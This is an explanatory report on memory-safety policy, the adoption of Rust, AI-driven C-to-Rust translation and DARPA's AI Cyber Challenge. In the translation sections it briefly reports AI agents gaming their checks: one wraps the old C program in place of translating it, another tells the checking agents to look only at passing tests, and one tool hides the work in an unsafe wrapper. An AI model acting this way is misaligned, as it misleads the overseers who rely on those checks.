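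In April 2023 CISA started Secure by Design, a wider campaign to shift responsibility for security from customers to software companies. That December it published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* with partners including the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand (CISA, 2023). A roadmap is a company's public plan for reducing and eventually eliminating memory errors. CISA suggested it might include a date after which the company would write new products or components in a memory-safe language.

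A February 2024 report by the White House Office of the National Cyber Director made the same case. GovCIO Media's *White House Calls on Software Devs to go ‘Memory Safe’* connects the report to the national strategy of making developers more responsible for security. The report also discussed safer hardware and formal methods, much the same technologies that CHERI and HACMS covered.

In *Product Security Bad Practices* (October 2024), CISA and the FBI set a date for manufacturers to have a memory safety plan. CISA's notice asking for public comments listed it as a bad practice if a manufacturer "does not publish a memory safety roadmap by January 1, 2026". For existing products, the agencies wanted only a plan and a reasonable effort to follow it, though TechRepublic's headline gave the impression that companies should abandon C and C++ by that date.

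Publishing a roadmap was voluntary. After receiving 78 comments, CISA and the FBI issued a second version of their list, *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), which is labeled "non-binding" and gives "the end of 2025" as the date for publishing a roadmap. It exempts products whose announced support ends before 2030, and it advises against new C and C++ products only where a memory-safe language is readily available. Companies could start by writing new components in a safe language, protect old code with compiler or hardware checks, and rewrite the riskiest parts over time.

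The NSA and CISA published another guide in June 2025, which CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* describes as covering the obstacles to adoption and practical ways around them. CPO Magazine explains that companies could limit rewrites to high-risk parts, such as encryption and the code that reads files. By then, official advice had moved closer to what Google was already doing.

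### How many roadmaps appeared?

tamnd (2026), a personal website with notes on the campaign, states that CISA had issued no overall tally by May 2026. It names three companies, Cloudflare, Fortinet and BeyondTrust, whose progress reports mentioned memory-safety roadmaps. A personal website is a weak source, and other companies may well have published plans. But without a count, CISA cannot show whether its deadline changed anything.

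CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267 companies, but that number is a poor measure of how many developers moved to memory-safe languages. The pledge had seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication and fewer default passwords. Another goal was to reduce at least one type of vulnerability within a year, and under CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* each company could choose the type. A company could therefore keep its promise by working on database flaws, without changing any of its C code.

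The pledge also left out many of the companies that officials worried about most. CISA aimed its list of bad practices mainly at software for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Fry (2024), in *Statement of Shane Paulsen Fry*, told Congress that the pledge excluded physical products and that no major manufacturer of critical infrastructure had signed it.

Industry had helped to write it. Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet, who co-led the industry side, told the same hearing that the drafters set goals and let companies decide how to reach them. Companies had pushed back against firmer commitments in CISA's original version, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The weaker terms probably led more companies to sign, but they made each signature less informative.

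### Secure by Design after 2025

Three senior advisers had led Secure by Design. Jack Cable left CISA in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures on 21 April, MeriTalk reports. Lord and Zabierek both accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid leave for federal employees who resigned. CISA's acting director said the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. In March, the software trade group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", although it did not name Secure by Design.

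CISA kept giving this advice after its main advocates resigned. It issued the June 2025 guide and mentioned Secure by Design again in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. In August 2026 it published a review of vulnerabilities from the previous two fiscal years, which again urged companies to eliminate whole types of flaws and publish roadmaps for those that remained.

Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belonged to types that had been on a list of the worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. It criticises CISA for not explaining why the voluntary pledges "underdelivered". A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief said that developers were still not following the guidance "at scale". The 41.5% figure is a limited test of the advice because attackers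 often exploit code that is many years old. A company could have moved all its new work to Rust in 2024 and still appear in the catalogue because of its older code.

Lord and Zabierek first moved to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In November 2026 they started a nonprofit to measure the state of software security and change the incentives behind it (Zabierek and Lord, 2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*). They are now asking for donations to do work they once led in government.

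### Why Android's memory errors fell

Google has published the best data on what happens when a large project changes languages. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than three-quarters, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). The count is more informative than the share, because the share can also fall when other kinds of flaws become more common.

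Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old C and C++ code. Engineers keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, but they also add flaws as long as they write new code in C++. If the new code is safe, the repairs gradually reduce the total number of flaws.

Suppose an operating system starts with 1,000 memory flaws, and engineers remove a fifth of those present each year. If all the new code is in C++, they also add 200 flaws a year, so the total stays at 1,000. The table shows what happens if they write half or all of the new code in a memory-safe language, assuming that safe code adds no memory flaws.

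| Years after the change | All new code in C++ | Half in a safe language | All in a safe language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 820 | 640 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 756 | 512 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 664 | 328 |

After five years of writing only safe code, about two-thirds of the flaws are gone, even though nobody has translated any old code. If half the new code were still in C++, the total would eventually settle at 500 flaws. The assumed repair rate, which leaves five-year-old code with about a third as many flaws as new code, is realistic. Google reported in 2024 that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

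By the same calculation, writing new code in memory-safe languages works better for actively developed software like Android than for the old equipment in a water plant. A company that rarely updates the software in its pumps or switches adds little new code, so a rule about new code changes little. Flaws in its old code remain if nobody is looking for them.

Android's improvement also had other causes. Google used fuzzing and strengthened its memory allocator during the same years, and much of the memory-safe code was in Java and Kotlin rather than Rust. Still, memory errors fell too quickly for Rust's critics to dismiss the change.

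### Linux, Windows and the order of events

Google announced in April 2021 that Android supported Rust for system code (TechRadar, *Google turns to Rust to remedy Android vulnerabilities*). The NSA's first paper came out nineteen months later. By the end of 2022, according to Google, Android's annual memory-safety vulnerabilities had already fallen from 223 to 85, so official advice cannot have caused that fall.

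Linux first included Rust code in version 6.1, released in December 2022 after years of preparation. Developers use Rust mainly for new drivers, and most of the kernel is still in C. Some maintainers opposed a second language because changes to the C code could break the Rust code that depends on it. In late 2025 the leading kernel developers agreed that Rust was no longer an experiment. Android's version of Linux 6.12 was Google's first kernel with Rust turned on, and included the company's first Rust driver in regular use.

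Microsoft also began early. In 2020 it started rewriting DWriteCore, a Windows library for displaying text, in Rust. In September 2022 Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, called for an end to new projects in C and C++. The following spring David Weston, the head of Windows security, said the Windows kernel contained about 36,000 lines of Rust. That was a tiny part of Windows, but it meant Rust was close to shipping in the core of the most widely used desktop operating system.

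| Date | Companies and open-source projects | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft publicly makes the case for Rust | |
| 2020 | Microsoft starts using Rust in DWriteCore | |
| April 2021 | Google announces Rust support in Android | |
| November 2022 | | NSA publishes its first paper |
| December 2022 | Linux 6.1 includes Rust support | |
| April 2023 | | CISA starts Secure by Design |
| December 2023 | | CISA and partners ask for roadmaps |
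| February 2024 | | White House publishes its report |
| October 2024 | | CISA and FBI set a date for roadmaps |
| 2025 | Android adds slightly more Rust than C++ | NSA and CISA publish another guide |

We therefore can't learn much from the largest companies about whether the advice worked. Companies that had no plans for Rust in 2022 would be a better test, but nobody seems to have collected comparable figures for them from before and after the campaign. Public research also contributed to Rust itself, but that is separate from the effect of the advice.

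### What C++ developers proposed instead

Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, answered the NSA in December 2022. He objected that the agency treated C and modern C++ as one language and ignored decades of work to make C++ safer. He also argued that safety involves more than memory safety. Like Sutter, he wanted to improve C++ so that companies could make existing programs safer without abandoning them.

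Stroustrup's main proposal is "profiles", which are groups of rules that a programmer can tell the compiler to enforce, such as a ban on calculating with raw addresses. The C++ standards committee did not finish profiles in time for C++26, the 2026 edition of the language, but it did add a hardened version of the standard library that checks bounds in many common operations. Sean Baxter had proposed adding borrowing rules like Rust's to C++, but the committee preferred profiles.

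The hardened library is a strong alternative for old code because a company can often turn it on by recompiling, and similar checks barely slowed Google's C++ code. But bounds checks do not stop use-after-free bugs. Profiles could help with those, although compilers still have to support them and programmers have to turn them on. For new code, Rust already offers stronger protection by default.

Fry objected to the cost of rewriting. His company, RunSafe Security, took about six months to move its product to Rust. He told Congress that doing the same for all critical infrastructure within five years was impossible, and cited a cost estimate of $40 trillion to $70 trillion. That estimate relies on a comparison with the Year 2000 bug and is too rough for planning. It also assumes a complete rewrite, while the version of the official list published a month later recommended starting with new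 code and high-risk parts.

RunSafe sells protection for programs that haven't been rewritten, so Fry had a commercial reason to emphasise how hard rewriting is. His points about certification are more convincing. Software for aircraft and cars has to meet safety standards, and he asked Congress to support certified tools for it. Faily found a similar obstacle to adopting CHERI in British defence software. AI may lower the cost of translating old C code, but a manufacturer would still have to certify the result.

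### An argument for engineers to take to their managers

The best case for the campaign is that it gave engineers an argument to use inside their own companies. A programmer may know that a file parser is dangerous but have no authority to spend three months replacing it. Before 2022 she could show her manager blog posts by Google and Microsoft, and afterwards she could add a paper from the NSA or CISA. CISA clearly had this use in mind, since the subtitle of its roadmap guide addressed "C-Suite Executives" as well as technical experts.

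Some evidence fits this account. Fry said that RunSafe "felt obligated as a security company" to move to a memory-safe language, and that the pledge had sped up its plans to be more open about its security. He did not say that RunSafe would have kept its old language without the campaign. RunSafe also sells security, so it had more reason than most companies to follow the advice.

The advice influenced other advocates too. Tweede golf, a Dutch software company that promotes Rust, wanted to raise awareness of memory safety in Europe as CISA and the White House had done in America, according to its *Update on our advocacy for memory safety*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, built a framework on the official recommendations. Its *Announcing the Release of “The Memory Safety Continuum”* describes the framework as a way for organisations to assess their progress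 and choose next steps, because few can become fully memory-safe at once. The framework might help a manufacturer write a useful roadmap, and it partly provides the shared vocabulary that Watson and colleagues want.

These examples show that people used the advice, but not how much code changed as a result. Companies had little to lose by ignoring it. The advice was most useful at companies that already had engineers who knew Rust and managers open to persuasion.

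### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is legally binding, whereas American companies could ignore CISA's roadmap date without penalty. The act covers most hardware and software that companies sell in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers that break its main security rules, including American companies that sell in Europe, face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

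The first major duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) began on 11 September 2026 (OpenSSF, *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers*, 2026). Manufacturers must now warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. This should give officials better information than the voluntary progress reports in the United States.

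The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, design them to limit the ways attackers can get in, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Volunteers who publish free code outside any business are exempt, and organisations that support open-source projects used in commercial products have lighter duties. Companies that build open-source components into their products remain responsible for the finished product.

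The act does not require Rust or any other language. A manufacturer may keep using C if it can show that the product meets the requirements. This avoids one problem with the Ada mandate, which forced a single language on projects that it did not always suit. But the act's effect on memory safety depends heavily on technical standards that Europe is still developing, since companies will usually follow these to show that they comply. Tweede golf has submitted comments on memory safety to a draft standard for this reason. If the final standards barely cover memory errors, a company could comply by patching its old C code faster, without changing how it writes new code.

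## Can public money and AI replace old C code?

Advice about new code does little for the C already in use. In 2024 DARPA announced a program to translate C into Rust automatically, and Bradley and Sastry want to spend $100 million on translating 100 million lines of open-source code by 2030. AI can now translate a C program of several thousand lines for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. But the translations often behave differently from the originals in ways that available tests miss, and someone has to maintain the new code.

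### What C code leaves out

Suppose a version of the visitor program stores a pointer to each name instead of the name itself, and changes it with this C function:

```c
void set_name(struct visitor *v, char *name) {
    v->name = name;
}
```

Here `char *` means that `name` is the address of a character. Nothing in the function shows how long the text is or how long it will stay in memory. It is also unclear whether the visitor record or the caller should eventually free it. The original programmer presumably knew, but the answer may be in another file or nowhere at all. A Rust programmer has to settle these questions in the code:

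```rust
fn set_name(v: &mut Visitor, name: String) {
    v.name = name;
}
```

A `String` stores its own length, and this function makes the record the owner of the text. Rust frees the old name as soon as a new one replaces it. That is correct if the caller has finished with the name. If the caller still needs it, the translator has to copy the text or let the record borrow it. Borrowing means changing the record's definition and possibly every function that uses the record.

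Translating C code also requires choosing which behaviour to keep. An exact translation of the visitor program would still make anyone with a nine-letter name an administrator. The C standard doesn't define what happens when a program writes past the end of an array, so there is no official behaviour to match. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) write in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* that silently changing a function's behaviour is the worst option, but that the best one is unclear.

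Older translators avoided these decisions. C2Rust, the best-known one, follows fixed rules and copies C's raw addresses into unsafe Rust, so its output has few of Rust's benefits. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) shows it turning a three-line greeting program into more than 30 lines. In tests reported in *ORBIT* (2026), a paper about a newer translator, about 70% of the lines in C2Rust's output were unsafe.

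### How an AI translator works

Most recent tools use a language model for the translation and ordinary software to check the result. Intel's IDEAS is a fairly simple example, which Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*:

1. The tool splits the C program into functions and data structures, and sorts them so that each piece comes after the pieces it depends on.
2. It sends the model one piece at a time, with the relevant Rust translated so far and examples of C code that uses the piece. The examples help the model work out what a vague pointer refers to.
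3. The Rust compiler checks the result, with a setting that forbids unsafe code. If it reports an error, the model tries again.
4. The model writes a wrapper that lets the remaining C code call the new Rust code. The tool then runs the program's tests on this mixture of languages.
5. If a test fails, the tool translates the piece again. Otherwise it moves on to the next one, and at the end it can discard the wrappers.

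The wrappers need unsafe code because they handle C pointers. A library that other C programs use has to keep its wrappers, or those programs would stop working with it.

### DARPA's TRACTOR program

DARPA (2024) announced TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, partly because the Defense Department keeps systems for a long time and depends heavily on languages like C. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the translated code should have "the same quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce". Wallach, who manages the program, had the idea in December 2022, and six teams began work in June 2025.

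The teams differ mainly in how they check whether a translation is correct. Intel relies on tests. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt) reports that a group led by the University of Wisconsin has a $5 million award to combine language models with formal verification. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a translator that makes many small changes and a separate tool that checks whether the C and Rust versions behave alike, even when they do several things at once. Aarno Labs (2025), which specialises in program analysis, leads another team.

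MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the tools independently, on small C programs and a few larger projects. It gives the teams some of the programs six months in advance and hides the rest. It measures correctness, safety, speed and how natural the Rust looks. The safety scores need human judgement. For example, one team's tool produced a safe function, then an unsafe wrapper that did the whole job without calling it.

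*ORBIT* reports that in the official evaluation, the six teams passed 82.2% on average on the first set of programs. The best team passed 98.7% and the worst 48.0%. These programs left out many of the features that make C hard to translate. The second set includes memory that one function allocates and another frees, but still excludes programs that do several things at once.

Intel has published its own results for the second set, which has 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, IDEAS translated 73 of them correctly without seeing any test results, and 75 when it could use them to make repairs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it translated 63 and 70. The results without tests are a better guide to quality, because a model given test results can fit its code to those tests.

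Intel also translated libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, with about 112,000 lines of C. This cost about $2,500, or roughly 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces. The researchers withheld the library's tests to see how hard the result would be to repair. The translation compiled without any unsafe code, but the command `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed at once. The model had left some functions as empty placeholders, which still compile. After eight hours of work and another $6.50 in AI fees, `git blame` gave the same output as the original on a large test case, though this repair covered only a small part of what the library does.

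### Six interpreters and their hidden tests

The most informative results for medium-sized programs come from outside TRACTOR. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Reboot, which was tested on six interpreters, programs that run code written in another language. Each had 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C. Interpreters are good candidates for translation because they often run untrusted code.

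Reboot divides a program by features. For a JavaScript interpreter, AI agents removed groups of features from the C version one at a time until it could do little more than print a message. They translated that tiny program into Rust and then restored the features, testing the whole program at each step. A person intervened 1 to 11 times per interpreter, for about five minutes each time, and wrote no code. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780.

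All six translations passed every test that Reboot had been given, but only 62% to 92% of the tests that the researchers had written separately and kept hidden. A company could hardly replace a working interpreter with one that fails even 8% of new tests. Newer models would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Reboot used.

The security results were much stronger. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter before translating it. The Rust version removed 14 of them and turned four into less serious failures, such as crashes. The other two were not memory-safety errors; they let an attacker exhaust the program's memory for nested calls. But most of the translated interpreters were slower than the originals, typically by 28% to 51%.

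The agents needed supervision. In one experiment without the step-by-step method, an agent "translated" a 23,000-line C interpreter by writing a new program that called the old one. On a second attempt, the agent in charge told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

### Errors that the translators' own tests missed

Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, suggests that published success rates are often too high. Hassnain tested all 11 translators whose developers had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form, comparing the results of the two versions on many generated inputs. Every translator's released code had defects. Of the 160 defects found, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs.

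One translation of `tail`, a tool that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines instead of the last three bytes. Another translated function appended the whole word "hello" instead of just its first letter. Neither mistake breaks memory safety, but a program that appends too much text could disclose data it was supposed to leave out.

The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the checks had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the error. Some of the tools used older models such as GPT-4o, so the error count is a poor guide to what current models can do. The weak checks are a more lasting problem because switching to a better model does not add the missing test inputs.

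AI may also help by writing the tests that guide translation. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. The tests exercised 88% of the code's branches on average and cost about $13 per library. They were as useful for guiding translation as tests written by experts. But no library had more than 3,500 lines, and tests that reach a line of code can still miss an error in it.

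### The Great Refactor

Bradley and Sastry think translation tools are nearly good enough and that the remaining work is to apply them. They propose a new non-profit organisation that would pick widely used, poorly funded libraries, translate them and persuade people to switch. The government would pay $50 million to $75 million over five years, and technology companies would contribute much of the rest of the $100 million. daily.dev's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software* lists finding this money among the project's remaining challenges.

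At $1 per line, the project would cost a thousandth of the industry estimate Wallach cites, which is $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 per line. The AI part of the budget, $5 million or 5 cents per line, looks realistic. Intel spent about 2 cents per line on libgit2, and Reboot's translations averaged between 4 and 15 cents.

The budget for checking looks much too small. It pays for 15 Rust engineers to validate translations over five years. Each would have to approve about 1.3 million lines a year, or roughly 6,000 every working day, and nobody can review code carefully at that speed. Bradley and Sastry call human review the main bottleneck and hope that automatic checks will do most of the validation, but such checks have been unreliable so far in Hassnain's results.

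### Would it save $2 billion?

The proposal estimates that translating 100 million lines would save $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploit costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Avoiding one vulnerability therefore saves an average of 0.005 × $4.8 million + $3,000, or $27,000, and the project would recover its $100 million after avoiding about 3,700 of them.

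Bradley and Sastry don't state how many flaws they expect to avoid, but $2 billion divided by $27,000 is about 74,000. They also assume that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors, so the 100 million lines would contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds, or roughly one per 1,000 lines. This rate is close to Google's historical figure of one memory flaw per 1,000 lines of C and C++, but it may be too high for old libraries, since Google also found that flaws become rarer as code ages.

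The 70% share is doubtful for some libraries as well. curl, which transfers data over the internet, is one of the most widely used C programs. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in the first ten and a half months of 2026 and thinks a language like Rust would have prevented only 14 of them (17%).

The table shows how the estimate changes with different inputs. If only a tenth of users switch, maintainers still have to repair the C version for everyone else, so the project saves nothing on fixes.

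| Assumption | Flaws avoided | Saving per flaw | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal's inputs | 74,000 | $27,000 | $2 billion |
| Memory errors are 17% of flaws, as in curl | 18,300 | $27,000 | $490 million |
| There are a tenth as many flaws | 7,400 | $27,000 | $200 million |
| Attackers exploit 0.05% of flaws | 74,000 | $5,400 | $400 million |
| A tenth of users switch | 74,000 | $2,400 | $180 million |
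| A tenth as many flaws, and a tenth of users switch | 7,400 | $2,400 | $18 million |
| An exploited flaw costs $48 million | 74,000 | $243,000 | $18 billion |

The project would still pay for itself if any one of these inputs were wrong by a factor of ten, but it could lose most of its money if two were. The exploitation rate is especially uncertain. A rate based on publicly known flaws would be too high if applied to all flaws, including those nobody will ever find. AI tools may also find and fix many of the flaws in the C code before it is translated, leaving fewer for the translation to remove.

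The assumed cost of an exploited flaw, on the other hand, could easily be too low. The calculation counts each flaw as a single incident, but a flaw in a popular library exposes thousands of organisations at once. Heartbleed cost an estimated $500 million to clean up, so preventing one more flaw like it would pay for the project five times over. The value of the Great Refactor therefore depends mostly on whether it reaches the few libraries where a disaster is likely, and much less on how many lines it translates.

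### Who maintains the translation?

In autumn 2026, two projects appeared that had rewritten curl in Rust, one for a claimed $8,600. Stenberg was amused but unimpressed. Over about three weeks, AI agents turned curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In that time, Stenberg's own project fixed more than 200 bugs, and the Rust version had none of those fixes. He argues that writing code once was never the hard part, and that the AI succeeded because curl's developers had spent decades producing documentation and thousands of tests.

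Stenberg is right about the burden, though he is obviously attached to his own project. The owners of a Rust version could have AI translate each new change to the C. He acknowledges that this would mean only about 11 changes a day, but they would depend on the old project indefinitely, and someone would still have to check the results. A project like dnsmasq, with one main maintainer, has a different problem. If that person doesn't know Rust, users may have to choose between the unsafe C code, which the maintainer understands, and a safer translation that nobody understands.

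There is little evidence on whether people can work with translated code. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) found that no one had tested with human programmers how easy the output of earlier translators was to maintain. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) found that even translations by people had substantial readability and documentation problems, though they did better than automatic ones on the most important safety measures.

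The Great Refactor budget includes $10 million in grants for maintainers. If the libraries averaged the size of curl, there would be about 540 of them, and an even split would give each around $18,500 over five years. Bradley and Sastry would give grants to only some projects, which makes more sense, but the others would need help from elsewhere.

Users also need a reason to switch. Wallach says TRACTOR must eventually convince a team to abandon its old C code, and he calls the evidence this requires "a high bar". Switching is easier if the Rust library keeps the old C interface, because other programs can use it without being rewritten. The developers of Linux distributions could then switch many users at once. But equipment that rarely receives updates would still run the old code.

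### What companies are already doing

InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google used AI to replace giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, with a Rust version. Google tested the new version with differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new programs on the same generated inputs and compares what they do. The Rust version was as fast as the original, but the translation still needed human oversight. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is paying for a PhD at the University of Bristol on automatic translation from C to Rust, according to Daws's *Canonical backs Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation* (2026).

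Microsoft's ambitions are larger but less certain. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, an engineer there, wrote in a job advertisement that he wanted to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030, at a rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Four days later he explained that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, which reprints both posts, warns other organisations against waiting for such tools, because they need to separate their systems into parts and write good tests before they can translate anything safely, and both take years of investment.

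These examples weaken the case for spending public money on translation itself. Private companies built the language models that IDEAS and Reboot use, and several of Reboot's developers work at Amazon. TRACTOR's clearest contribution so far is a public set of tests that any developer can use. No single company had much reason to build one for its competitors. Google also replaced giflib, the kind of shared library that Bradley and Sastry expect the market to neglect, because Google's own products depended on it. Public money would add most for libraries that no large company feels responsible for, such as those in cheap routers and industrial equipment. It would have to pay for maintainers and updates for those libraries as well as the translation.

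## What did the AI Cyber Challenge test, and what did its systems achieve?

Translating a C program can remove many flaws at once, but it leaves the maintainer with unfamiliar code. Fixing flaws one by one changes much less of the code. DARPA has held two prize contests for cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In the second, the AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software, and patched 43. They also found some flaws that nobody had planted. These results were impressive in 2025, but *SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026), a study of the final, found that ordinary tools could have detected or patched about half of the planted flaws, and that the ranking depended mostly on which systems kept running.

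### The Cyber Grand Challenge and Mayhem

DARPA's first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ran from 2014 to 2016. More than 100 teams started, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. Each team's system received the same compiled programs, without their source code, and had to find their flaws, patch its own copies and attack the other teams' copies. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on the system that won the second contest, calls the first a proof of concept "on a contrived computer architecture".

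Lunge Technology's archive of the final, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds over about nine hours. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. The judges multiplied each score by availability, so a system lost points if the programs it was defending stopped working. Communications of the ACM reports that Mayhem won despite an availability crisis in the middle of the game. Mayhem was also, according to DARPA (2016), the first machine invited to DEF CON's hacking tournament for humans, where it finished last of 15.

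ForAllSecure sold automated security testing, raised $36 million and later changed its name to Mayhem Security. In November 2025 it became part of Bugcrowd, which pays outside hackers to find flaws in its customers' software. Mayhem had 11 employees at the time (CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*). Bugcrowd didn't disclose the price but told SecurityWeek that the deal had nearly doubled its own valuation, which is hard to check without a price (SecurityWeek's *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem*). Mayhem shipped as a product, but a company of 11 people nine years after the final had clearly not made automatic patching usual practice.

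### From 42 teams to seven

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. This time the systems worked on the source code of real projects, and finalists had to publish their systems as open source. A semifinal in August 2024 narrowed the field from 42 teams to seven.

Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, writes that each finalist received $2 million to improve its system. The top three teams won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered each finalist $200,000 to adapt its system to software used in critical infrastructure. These sums total $23.9 million, excluding the cost of running the contest, which involved more than 100 organisations.

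Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the competition technical support, and each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft provided cloud credits for the semifinal and lent experts to the organisers and teams. The donations were small compared with the prize money, but they let university teams experiment with expensive models.

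In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had also found an input that triggered the flaw. This held back systems that were good at patching but weak at finding flaws. For the final, the organisers changed the rule so that a system could score for a patch even if only its rivals or the organisers had triggered the flaw.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

Each challenge in the final consisted of source code, a deadline and tools for building the program. Some challenges gave a system 12 hours to search a whole project. Others gave it six hours to find flaws that a change to the code had introduced or exposed, a check a maintainer might want before accepting the change. Every scored challenge also included at least one harness, a small program that passes a string of bytes to the code under test. A harness for the visitor program from the first section would pass the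 bytes as the visitor's name.

A system starts by looking for places where the program might fail. Five of the seven finalists did this in two ways at once. They ran fuzzers, often starting from inputs that a language model had designed after reading the harness, and they used models and older analysis tools to search the source code for suspicious lines. In the visitor program, these searches would probably flag the call to `strcpy`.

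The system then needs an input that triggers the flaw, known in the contest as a proof of vulnerability. Teams usually had the model write a short Python script to generate this input, because a script can handle details such as compression or the exact length of a field. The system tests the input by running the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when it does something illegal. The usual sanitizer for memory errors would stop the visitor program at a twelve-letter name but miss the nine-letter one, as CHERI does by default.

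A crash report shows where the program stopped, but the mistake may be elsewhere in the code. Four finalists used one component to find the cause and then another to write the patch. The systems then rebuilt the program, retried the input that had caused the crash, and usually ran the project's own tests. If something failed, the model received the error message and wrote a new patch.

Before submitting anything, the system had to work out which crashes came from the same flaw, since one mistake can cause hundreds of different crashes. It then submitted the input and the patch, and could link them in a "bundle" to show that they belonged together. The teams could not help with any of this because they had no contact with their systems after deploying them (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

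The finalists differed most in how much they trusted language models. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, combined many independent methods, including eight patching agents, so that if one agent failed, another might succeed. Trail of Bits gave cheaper models narrow tasks and used ordinary software for the rest. Theori, a security company, let its models make more of the decisions. A small team called All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had AI write over 90% of its system's code. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that Team Atlanta was apparently the only finalist to train its own version of a language model, a small one for analysing C code.

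### A worked example of the scoring

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) made a triggering input worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, since a patch saves a maintainer more work. A system could also earn up to 1 point by judging whether a report from another tool described a real flaw. All these values fell steadily to half by the deadline:

points = full value × (0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time))

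A correct bundle added half the combined points of its input and patch, plus up to 3 more if it matched one of the reports. A wrong bundle subtracted points. The judges then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct.

Suppose a system has 12 hours to search the visitor program. It submits a triggering input after three hours and a patch after six, and links them in a bundle.

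| Step | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering input, 9 hours left | 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) | 1.75 |
| Patch, 6 hours left | 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) | 4.5 |
| Correct bundle | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) | 3.1 |
| Total if everything was correct | | 9.4 |
| Total with 3 wrong submissions as well | 9.4 × 0.94 | 8.8 |
| Total with 12 wrong submissions as well | 9.4 × 0.59 | 5.5 |

A system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points. The organisers wanted teams to try risky methods, which is reasonable in a research contest. Volunteer maintainers would be much less forgiving, because they would have to read every wrong report.

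The standard for patches was stricter. A patch had to stop every known triggering input for a flaw, including inputs from rival teams, and the program still had to pass its tests. If a patch for the visitor program blocked only names of exactly twelve letters, a rival's forty-letter name would still trigger the flaw.

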